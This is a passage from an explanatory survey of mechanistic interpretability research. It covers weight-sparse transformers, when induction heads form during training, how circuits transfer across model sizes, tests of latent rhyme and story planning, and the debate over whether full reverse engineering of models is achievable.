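Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Modern chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. If the nonzero weights are scattered, a chip must either process the zeros as well or use slower circuits. On Nvidia's H100, the fast circuits perform about 989 trillion operations a second and the slower ones about 60 trillion. Training also requires calculating updates for the zero weights.

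Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect this type of model to match the most capable ones. They hope to build readable models up to about the level of GPT-3 and use them to learn which patterns to look for elsewhere. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao describes having to train a new model as a downside that the team accepts in return for clean circuits.

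According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, it is also still difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and even GPT-2 small has more than that. More capable models may do some tasks in ways that have no simple description. If so, larger sparse models would still have circuits too complicated to read.

Limiting the number of active neurons seems to raise the loss less. In the 35 models that Korznikov and colleagues trained, going from 64 active neurons to 8 raised the loss by about 3%, according to a formula fitted to the results. Making the layer about 2.3 times wider would compensate. But the main model still needed eight times as many neurons as a dense model with the same loss. In the widest model with eight active neurons per layer, 23% of the neurons were almost never active. All of these models were trained on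 simple stories, so the size of these drawbacks on broader text is unknown.

Training a model to be readable is harder to justify when an ordinary model's neurons already give small circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that they do in some settings.

### From readable models to ordinary ones

Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models have high losses on largely the same tokens. Their losses on individual tokens were about as strongly correlated as those of two dense models trained from different random starts. But two models can make similar predictions with different circuits, so a readable model may still solve a task differently from a dense one.

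A dense model and a sparse one can seem to share a circuit or not, depending on how the circuits are compared. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse versions of a transformer with 416 million parameters to choose the next step in short proofs. They compared the dense version with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The two shared many of their ten highest-scoring attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between heads with equal scores, but far fewer when ties were broken at random. The overlap between groups of connections was low, and sometimes close to chance. Their sparsest model still had 10% of its weights nonzero, so these results may not apply to models with only 1 in 1,000 nonzero.

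Gao and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by training a sparse model to match a particular dense one. At each attention and feed-forward layer, a "bridge" converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another map converts them back. They trained for accurate conversion. They also ran mixtures of the two models, such as the early layers of the dense model followed by the later layers of the sparse one, and trained these to match the dense model's predictions.

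They tested this on a four-layer dense model that was about to close a string with a double quotation mark. In the matching sparse model, they changed the channel for the type of quotation mark from double to single, then used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of producing a single quotation mark rose steeply. A second edit, to a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

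These two edits show that a readable channel can be used to find a direction that controls an ordinary model's output. The dense model may not compute the quotation mark type with the same few neurons and connections, because training required the two models' activations to correspond but allowed their weights to differ. The researchers call these results preliminary, and they chose both channels by hand.

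## How these mechanisms form during training

Most work on these mechanisms examines finished models, but researchers can also see when each mechanism appears by saving snapshots during training. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. Their model had about 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads and no feed-forward layers. They trained it for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile.

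### From word pairs to induction heads

Hoogland and colleagues divided the training into five stages:

| Training steps | Main change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | Word pairs | Predictions come closest to bigram frequencies at about step 900 |
| 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens | Loss on the last token of these sequences falls relative to other text, and removing position information begins to raise the loss |
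| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads | Two first-layer heads attend more and more to the preceding token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads | Two second-layer heads score higher for prefix matching on repeated random tokens |
| 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found | None |

In-context learning improves suddenly when the induction heads form, as it does in Olsson and colleagues' models. This improvement appears as a sudden drop in the in-context learning score, not in the average loss over all tokens.

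The stages overlap. In the second stage, the heads that later form the induction circuit begin to read from and write to the same residual stream directions, before their attention patterns or the model's predictions show any sign of induction.

The order resembles the one Elhage and Olsson's teams found in finished models of increasing depth, from bigrams to skip-trigrams to induction. But none of the scores in the table measures skip-trigrams, so their place in the order is uncertain. Later ablations of the finished 3-million-parameter model showed that its other six second-layer heads mainly help predict common sequences, including ones that skip tokens.

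### How much the weights can move

The stage boundaries come from a separate measure, the local learning coefficient, written λ. It describes how freely a model's weights can move without raising the loss, and a low value means more freedom. Consider all the weight settings near the trained ones whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume they fill. As ε shrinks,

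V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant. (The full formula can also include a logarithmic factor.) Three examples with a single weight w show what λ captures:

| Loss above the minimum | Width of the range with loss up to 0.01 | Width with loss up to 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0.63 | 0.20 | 1/4 |
| 0 (w has no effect) | no limit | no limit | 0 |

If every weight in a model behaved like the first row, λ would be half the number of weights, or about 1.5 million here. In neural networks, λ can be much lower because many changes to the weights have no effect or cancel out.

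Nobody can calculate this volume directly for a language model, so Hoogland and colleagues took random steps around the current weights, biased towards low loss and towards the starting point. The less the loss rose on average, the lower their estimate of λ. They plotted λ over training and placed the boundaries where the curve briefly levelled off.

This method can detect a change before anyone knows what mechanism to look for. But the researchers looked for matching changes in the model after they had found the boundaries, so the match is weaker evidence than if they had listed the changes in advance. They also do not claim that changes in λ cause the mechanisms to form. Between steps 6,500 and 8,500, λ fell, which suggests that the model became simpler while its previous-token heads were forming, but the reason is unknown.

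*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) applied the measure to individual heads in the same kind of model. The curves for all the heads were similar at first but later diverged according to the type of head.

### Similar phases in other models

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tested whether language models develop in a common order, using 1,418 training snapshots of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models were trained on two datasets and used three architectures: transformers, Mamba and RWKV (a modern recurrent network). For each snapshot, the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to words in web sentences with how common each word is, how often it follows the preceding four words, and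 how close its meaning is to that of the earlier words.

Every model went through the same three phases. First, its predictions came to depend strongly on how common each word is. That influence then weakened while the influence of the preceding four words grew, and finally both levelled off. The three quantities together explained 86–98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities at the peak of the first phase, and still explained at least half later in training.

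This extends Nguyen's finding that predictions move from shorter n-gram rules to longer ones. The timing was less consistent. Larger Pythia models generally reached the phases earlier, but the larger of two GPT-2 sizes reached them later. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the phases may come mainly from the task of predicting the next word. They examined only the models' predictions, so their results do not show that the three architectures develop the same internal mechanisms.

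### Predicting when induction heads appear

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the start of induction-head formation depends on how much text the model reads in each update. If each update uses B texts of C tokens, induction heads begin to form after about

574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62) updates

Larger batches produce induction heads in fewer updates but after more text. With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens per batch, the heads should form after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 128 texts per batch, they should form after about 1,300 updates, or 170 million tokens.

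Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. The correlation between predicted and observed token counts was 0.986. Some of this agreement is automatic, because both counts include the tokens per update, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million.

Repetition in the training text affected how strong induction heads became, but had no significant effect on when they appeared. Aoyama and colleagues then generated text in which they controlled how often the first token of an earlier pair recurred, and how often the second token followed it again. When 10% of tokens were such recurrences, induction heads formed if the second token followed 30% of the time, but not if it followed 20% of the time. When it followed only 10% of the time, no induction heads formed, however common the recurrences were.

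### How a head responds to a shift in the data

The learning coefficient can show that something in a model has changed, but not which text the change concerns. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, introduced susceptibilities to connect parts of a model to patterns in its data. A susceptibility estimates how a component, such as an attention head, would respond if the data contained slightly more of one token in one context. Researchers can estimate it without retraining the model:

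χ = −Cov(L(w) − L(w\*), ℓ(w) − L(w))

Here w\* stands for the trained weights and w for random variations in which only that head's weights change. L is the average loss over the data, and ℓ is the loss on the chosen token. The covariance is positive when the two differences tend to rise and fall together.

Suppose that one variation of an induction head raises the average loss by 0.01 and the loss on the "ko" of a repeated "Zelko" by 0.10, and another raises them by 0.03 and 0.50. The susceptibility is −0.0019. The negative value suggests that the head normally helps to predict "ko", because variations that damage the model also make "ko" less likely. A positive value suggests that the head makes the token less likely. Baker and colleagues interpret these signs relative to the head's average over many tokens.

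They calculated susceptibilities for all 16 heads of the 3-million-parameter model and used principal component analysis to find the main ways the heads' values vary together. The first component, which was nearly the same for every head, separated the starts of words from their ends. It explained 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second.

The second component separated the heads in the induction circuit from the rest, and repeated pairs of tokens from word endings. The same grouping of heads appeared in all four training runs, so it is unlikely to be an accident. But this component explained only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second. The researchers could recognise it because earlier work had already identified the circuit. Such a small component would be harder to interpret in a model whose circuits were unknown.

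### The "embryology" of a model

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed these responses through training. They treated each token in its context as a point with 16 coordinates, one susceptibility per head. They then mapped the points at four stages of training using UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together.

The map is long and thin, and it thickens as the induction circuit forms. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, repeated pairs separate from other tokens. The second component's share of the variance among these pairs rises from 2.3% to 6.4%, so the evidence for the thickening doesn't come only from how the map looks.

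The maps also revealed a previously unknown "spacing fin" on one side, formed by spaces and line breaks that follow long runs of other spaces. Those that follow longer runs are generally further out. This suggests that the model learns to count spaces, but nobody has explained how. The maps from four training runs looked similar, but UMAP can distort distances, and the fin probably depends partly on a tokenizer that produces many separate space tokens.

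### Clusters in Pythia-14M

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied susceptibilities to Pythia-14M after training. Their algorithm searched 780,000 tokens in context and found 510 clusters whose members were close to one another and well separated from the rest.

Some clusters separate different uses of the same token. For example, asterisks that mean multiplication and asterisks that mark italics fall into different clusters. Other clusters group different tokens with the same function, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. In most of the 30 clusters sampled at random, a single theme described more than 90% of the examples.

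Of the 510 clusters, 259 (51%) matched a sparse autoencoder feature, meaning that the feature was unusually active on the cluster's tokens. The features came from the larger Pythia-70M because none were available for Pythia-14M. Gordon and colleagues warn against overinterpreting the match rate, since each token belongs to at most one cluster but can activate several features. The overlap is good evidence that both methods detect some of the same patterns, but it doesn't show that they divide the model into the same parts.

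### Changing the circuit by changing the data

If susceptibilities describe how a model responds to its data, researchers should be able to work backwards from a desired change in the model to a change in the data. Wang and Murfet (2026) tested this on the induction circuit in *Patterning*. They scored training tokens on the second component from the 3-million-parameter model, and many tokens in repeated pairs got strongly negative scores. They then trained new models with these tokens weighted at zero, one, two or four times their normal weight in the loss, and left the weight of tokens with positive scores unchanged.

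They trained four models with each weighting:

| Weight of strongly negative tokens | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none formed |
| 1 (normal) | Usually one formed, sometimes two |
| 2 | Formed earlier and had higher prefix-matching scores |
| 4 | Formed earlier and had higher scores, often three heads |

Previous-token heads followed a similar pattern. This is the strongest causal evidence from susceptibilities, because the researchers used the model's measured responses to choose the tokens and then changed how the circuit formed. But the intervention wasn't perfectly targeted, since giving these tokens no weight also changed the heads' responses to word endings, numbers and opening brackets.

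Susceptibilities may not have been needed to choose the tokens. Sahin and colleagues had already weakened induction heads by excluding from the loss the tokens that these heads can predict. Comparing susceptibilities with a simple program that marks repeated token pairs would show whether they do better.

Wang and Murfet also tried to control which of two rules a model learns for brackets. One rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires correct nesting. Both fit the original training data perfectly. Adding almost-nested strings to the data raised λ for models that used the nesting rule. All 100 retrained models learned the counting rule, as the theory predicted.

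In the reverse test, the researchers added strings with almost equal numbers of brackets, hoping to raise λ for the counting rule. Instead, λ fell for both rules, but it fell more for nesting, and more of the retrained models then learned to check nesting. The theory predicted this increase, but not the way λ changed.

### Does training follow the theory?

The theory behind λ and susceptibilities doesn't describe gradient descent, the step-by-step method that trains these models. It describes a Bayesian posterior, which gives every possible setting of the weights a probability based on the data. With n training examples, the posterior favours regions of weights where this sum is low:

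n × loss + λ × ln n

Suppose that a simple solution has a λ of 50, while a more complex one has a λ of 100 and a loss that is 0.01 lower. With 1,000 examples, the lower loss counts 10 in the complex solution's favour and the higher λ counts 345 against it, so the posterior favours the simple solution. With 100,000 examples, these figures become 1,000 and 576, so the posterior favours the complex one. This would explain why a model might learn word pairs first and a more complex circuit later.

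But gradient descent follows one path through the possible weights, and nobody has proved that it favours the same solutions as the posterior. Wang and Murfet call this a hypothesis and count their results as evidence for it. The induction experiment is weak evidence, because removing the reward for predicting repeated pairs should discourage induction heads whether or not training resembles Bayesian inference.

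The methods involve other approximations. The theory defines λ only at a minimum of the loss, but researchers estimate it throughout training. Susceptibilities describe very small shifts in the data, whereas a weight of zero or four is a large shift. Baker and colleagues say the random sampling settings affect the estimates in ways they don't yet understand well. The evidence is also narrow because most of these studies come from one research group, Timaeus, and several use the same 3-million-parameter model.

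### Moving an induction circuit into a new model

A more direct test is to give a model an induction circuit before training and see whether it helps. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) studied "pre-pretraining", a short first phase of training on a small, often artificial dataset. They used 127-million-parameter models and replaced the tokenizer, embeddings and output layer between phases, so the second phase couldn't reuse anything tied to particular tokens.

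After training on 10 million words of English in the second phase, models first trained on English had up to 45% lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss) than models without a first phase, a difference in loss of about 0.60 nats. A first phase of German or Turkish lowered perplexity by up to 35% and 37%, respectively. Lists of part-of-speech tags lowered it by up to 20%, and an artificial language of brackets by up to 11%.

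The models trained on English and on part-of-speech tags had formed induction circuits and kept using the same heads in the second phase. The artificial bracket language produced no induction heads in the first phase. To find out how much the circuit mattered, Fittschen and colleagues copied parts of the English-trained model into new models with random weights. They measured the effect after 30 million words:

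| Starting point for the second phase | Share of the full benefit |
|---|---|
| First layer only | 14% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% |
| First layer and six induction-circuit heads | 79% |
| Hand-built circuit | 102% |
| English-trained model with these circuit parts randomised | 6% |

The six circuit heads were two previous-token heads and four induction heads. The copied first layer contains many other weights, so some of the 79% could come from knowledge of English. The hand-built circuit makes this unlikely to be the main cause, because the researchers copied none of the English-trained model's weights into it. They designed it using measurements of that model's behaviour on random tokens.

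Most of the benefit disappeared once a model without a first phase formed its own induction circuit, after roughly 15 to 30 million words. By 300 million words, the English-trained model's advantage was only 0.8%, within the variation between runs. The best model trained first on brackets was still 3% ahead, although it had no induction heads to carry over. The source of that smaller but longer-lasting benefit is unknown.

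## Which findings hold in larger models, and what small models lack

Several mechanisms from small text models recur in larger ones. Induction heads appear in models with billions of parameters, and subnetworks that make bigram predictions appear in models with up to a billion. About half of the token clusters in Pythia-14M match features from the larger Pythia-70M. Whole circuits are harder to compare because researchers can't use a head's position in one model to find its counterpart in another. Instead, they look for the same sequence of steps, whichever heads perform them.

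### Early tests of transfer

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the two-name analysis on GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers compared with GPT-2 small's 12. They found the same kinds of heads, including the inhibition heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. In GPT-2 medium, however, the negative name mover lowers the logit of the repeated name instead of the correct one, and it contributes more to the logit difference than any other head.

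Merullo and colleagues then gave GPT-2 medium a different task. Each prompt lists three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model must give the colour of one of them. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 were the same as in the two-name task. The model always answered with one of the three colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but spread their signal over all the colours. When the researchers adjusted four heads to act as they do in the two-name task, accuracy rose to 93.7%. This is good evidence of a shared mechanism, because they used their knowledge of one circuit to repair another. Circuits don't always overlap this much. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for choosing a later year shares almost no heads with the one for choosing a name.

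In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked the circuits for four simple tasks during the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Attention heads called name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens regardless of model size, as the model learned to choose the right name or just before.

The heads in these roles later changed, but the steps stayed the same. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after 4 billion training tokens and stopped acting as one at 30 billion, while the model's performance held steady. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the model's choice depended on each step. The figure was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, at every snapshot they tested after the circuit had formed. The circuits did differ across model sizes. Larger models had larger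 circuits, which included duplicate-token heads that Pythia-160M lacked.

All these models shared an architecture and a training corpus, which makes agreement more likely. The tasks also had to be easy enough for small models, so this kind of comparison can't cover abilities that appear only in large ones. Even with this constraint, Pythia-70M couldn't do the two-name task.

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, had already examined one such ability in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. It chose the right letter on multiple-choice questions 68% of the time. Versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, about what guessing would give. Direct logit attribution and activation patching still worked on the 70-billion-parameter model. Out of 5,200 attention heads and feed-forward layers, 45 accounted for 80% of the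 total positive direct effect on the right letter, and patching all 45 together recovered almost all of the model's performance.

The tools for locating these parts scaled up better than the explanation of what they compute. Some heads attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it, and they seem to identify it as "the nth item in a list". That description worked for the usual A, B, C and D but only partly when Lieberum and colleagues replaced them with random letters.

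### The same steps in different places

Later work has made it clearer that a list of parts is a poor way to compare mechanisms, even within one model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studied how models continue a repeated sequence of tokens, using tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common. Each band gave a different circuit, but connections found with only one band also helped on the others, and a core shared by most of the bands kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Even repeating the search within one band gave different connections. When several connections can do the same job, small changes in the prompts affect which ones the search finds.

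Comparisons between models of different families are consistent with this. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M group related tasks in nearly the same way, but the heads that many tasks share are concentrated in the first three layers of GPT-2 small and lie elsewhere in Pythia-160M. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compares two code models. Both have circuits for the same concepts, but they process those concepts in different layers, and the circuits build up differently from layer to layer. With only two models, we can't tell whether the training text, the architecture or the random starting weights caused these differences.

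The simplest mechanisms are the most consistent across models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) shows that previous-token heads form at roughly the same point in training in copies of Pythia-14M that start from different random weights. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), previous-token and induction heads formed within the first 2% of training in three models of about a billion parameters each, but the circuits for tasks that combine several skills differed between the models. If these circuits also differ between frontier models, each model would need its own analysis, but three models of this size are weak evidence that they do.

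Larger models may not always be harder to interpret. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) removed attention heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until performance on a task had fallen by 80%. The Qwen2.5 models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values, while each head in Pythia has its own.

| Heads removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
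|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two names | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeated random tokens | over 20 | 22 | 28 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Recalling facts | 135 | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that the type of attention matters more than size, but acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data and tokenizer. Another problem is that in the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for both names and facts is in the first layer. The model may need that head to process almost any text. If so, removing it would ruin performance on the task without revealing a compact circuit for it.

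A more practical use of small models is to predict which parts of a larger model matter to a task. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, scored how much each part of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model mattered to a task. They learned a table of weights that converts these scores into scores for the parts of a 3-billion-parameter Llama. To test the table, they trained it on five tasks and used it to predict the larger model's circuit for a sixth.

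Average faithfulness over circuits of increasing size was 0.44 for predicted circuits, 0.38 for circuits found directly in the larger model, and 0.25 for random scores. Much of the predicted circuits' advantage came from arithmetic, where the direct method did no better than chance. The direct method did better on two sets of science questions. Predictions were less accurate for larger gaps in size and for Qwen models. Scrambling the small model's scores made the predictions worse on all six tasks, so the scores contain useful information, but some of the information also comes from the larger model, whose outputs Shao and colleagues used to train the table. A predicted circuit shows which parts of the larger model to examine but doesn't explain what they compute.

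### Latent planning and "an accountant"

Nearly all the circuits above explain a single next word. When a model writes a sentence or a story, it might also settle on a later word in advance and write towards it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, call this latent planning if it happens in the model's activations and not in written-out reasoning. They set two conditions:

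- Forward planning: the model has an internal representation of a word or concept that causes it to produce that word at least two tokens later.
- Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to choose earlier words that suit the planned one.

Their simplest test uses prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", but only because "accountant" follows. A model that picks "an" for this reason meets both conditions. The second condition excludes cases like "The capital of Texas is Austin". The model may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

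Hanna and Ameisen tested how well Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters choose between "a" and "an". The two smallest always chose "a", the more common article. Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the failures. In a similar task about dogs leaving, models below 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

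Using transcoders, the researchers found features for the planned word, such as "accountant", that were active before the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely where the model had been right, and multiplying them by five made it more likely where the model had been wrong, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a". The interventions did much less when the researchers held all other features fixed, so that only the direct effect on the logit of "an" remained. Most of the influence therefore passes through other features, including some that favour a particular article.

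### Does a model choose its rhyme in advance?

Rhyme gives a longer-range test of whether models plan ahead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Changing those features at that point changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Several groups have since looked for the same kind of planning in open models, with results that seem to conflict.

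In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took the average difference in activations between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, and added it at a single token near the end of the first line. In one example, this changed the end of the second line from "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light". To test for backward planning, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line must have made that rhyme more likely. They conclude that even models with 1 billion parameters plan, though more weakly than large ones.

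Hanna and Ameisen also changed the rhyme by altering features at the end of the first line. The 14-billion-parameter model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with its normal rhyming rate of about 60%. In a stricter test of backward planning, they checked whether the words written under the intervention suited the new rhyme better than the original words did. With the steering still applied, the model produced the new rhyme about equally often after either version. They found signs of planning only over short phrases, such as "in the night", and only in a minority of couplets.

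*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) distinguishes information a model contains from information it uses. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict a couplet's rhyming word from activations at the line break. The advantage of these probes over probes at the next position grew with model size in all three families tested, and was clear in the largest model of each. Replacing the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme redirected the rhyme 67% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but at most 7% of the time in the 13 other models, including one with 70 billion parameters. In nearly all of those 13 models, swapping the last word of the first line redirected the rhyme far more often, but it did almost nothing in the smallest Qwen model.

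In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme information moves from the last word to the line break at around layer 30. Five attention heads account for about 90% of the effect. Maar and colleagues likewise found that steering at the line break worked well in Gemma-3-27B but not in most other models.

The most recent test, in Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), covers the smallest models. Jacopin tried to redirect rhymes at the line break in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a word there made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples but left the rhyme, six words later, unchanged. Replacing all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Interventions had a real effect on the rhyme only immediately before the rhyming word. Jacopin treats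 this as a limit on where the Claude result applies, not as a refutation of it.

| Study | Evidence required | Models that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | Steering the first line changes the rhyme, and the second line alone favours its rhyme | All 23, from 1 billion parameters, more weakly in small ones |
| Hanna and Ameisen | A representation causes both the later word and earlier words that suit it | 14 billion parameters for "a" or "an"; little sign of it in couplets |
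| Ma and Rui | Swapping activations at the line break changes the rhyme | Gemma-3-27B only |
| Jacopin | An intervention at the line break changes the rhyme | None, up to 2.6 billion parameters |

Much of the conflict disappears when the definitions are compared. Suppose a model doesn't use the rhyme until the end of the second line, when it attends to the last word of the first. Changing that earlier word would still change the rhyme, even though the model planned nothing. Steering at the last word of the first line therefore can't distinguish planning from improvisation. The line break is a better place to test, because any rhyme information there must have come from another position. But a negative result there isn't conclusive, since a model could store its plan elsewhere.

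The real disagreement is over backward planning in small models. The test with the deleted first line shows that second lines suit their rhymes, but the topic could explain some of this fit. For example, first lines ending in "-ight" may often be about the night sky, and a second line about stars would favour "light" whether or not the model had planned that word. Comparing steered with unsteered lines on the same topic would help settle this.

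These studies tested only models larger than GPT-2 small. The smallest of these had nearly five times as many parameters, and it failed nearly every test. Long-range planning would be surprising in a model trained on children's stories, but a version of the "an accountant" test with words such as "apple" would be easy to run.

### What a model encodes about a whole story

Small story models represent some properties of a story as a whole. Finke and colleagues trained probes for topic, theme, style and narrative feature on about 250,000 stories. Each probe took a weighted average of the activations at every token and applied a linear classifier. In every SimpleStories model except the smallest, which has 1.25 million parameters, the probes recovered the labels better than GPT-4o-mini did from the text. The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on labelled stories, while GPT-4o-mini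 was given only the text and a list of possible answers.

In control experiments, probes on a model with random weights reached about 40% of the accuracy of those on the trained model. When the researchers disabled attention in the trained model, so that each token's vector held no information about the other tokens, the probes kept 50–80% of their accuracy. A large part of the signal must therefore come from individual words, such as "pirate" or "dinosaur", and the rest from context the model gathered. Because the probes were applied to the finished story, they can't show whether the model already represented a topic or an ending when it began.

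Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, tested this more directly in four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. They divided 2,000 generated stories into 23,355 events and labelled each by whether it changed a character's thoughts or feelings, a relationship, or the world of the story. Probes on the activations at the end of one event predicted the types of at least the next four events better than predictions based only on how often each type occurred overall.

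But the text so far also helps to predict what comes next. If two characters have just quarrelled, a change in their relationship is likely whether or not the model has planned one. Jung and colleagues therefore compared the probes with classifiers trained on a separate model's representations of the text. The probes did better only for the next event. For later events, there is no good evidence that the storytelling model had information beyond what a reader could infer. Strong steering towards or away from relationship events changed how often they occurred in OLMo-3.1-32B, but the same method failed in Gemma-4-31B, where the probes had worked at least as well as in OLMo.

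### The dispute over full reverse engineering

Researchers disagree about what to study next in light of these findings. Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse transformers, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the field should still aim to understand neural networks completely, starting with small ones. Two models can behave alike in every test for different reasons, and only understanding their mechanisms would distinguish them. Gao also considers the steady improvement in finding small, faithful circuits to be measurable progress.

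*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, recommends starting from a concrete safety problem in a current model, trying the simplest method first, and judging it by its results on a measurable task. On this view, a partial explanation is good enough if it solves the problem.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that reverse engineering will succeed. They argue that large models are complex systems whose behaviour may have no explanation that is both accurate and short enough for a person to grasp. They also argue that years of effort have produced little of practical use. They would rather study models from the top down, through patterns spread across many neurons.

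The underlying disagreement between Gao's team and the sceptics is about how short an accurate explanation can be. The 12-node circuit for closing quotation marks supports Gao's team. Two other results support the sceptics. In Chinchilla, a simple description of a few heads failed once the answer letters changed, and in a small model, even 150 weight subcomponents didn't fully account for the prediction of "her" after "The princess lost". Nobody knows which kind of case is more typical of capable models.

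They also differ on how much a small model can reveal about a large one. The Pythia results support Gao's approach for tasks that both small and large models can do. Answering multiple-choice questions and planning for "an" are evidence against it, because small models don't do these things reliably, so a complete explanation of a small model could leave them out. Gao's approach would depend on whether the abilities that small models lack are built from the same basic operations, as the shared heads in GPT-2 medium suggest, or require new ones.

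The case for pragmatic methods depends on how often partial methods mislead. Maar and colleagues studied 23 models using only averages of activations, while the more detailed transcoder study covered a single model family. But Ma and Rui's probes found rhyme information at the line break in models that didn't use it there, so a safety monitor built on such a probe could track a signal that doesn't affect the model's behavior. A pragmatist can answer that intervening on the model would expose the problem, as it did here, even if the rest of the network remained unexplained.
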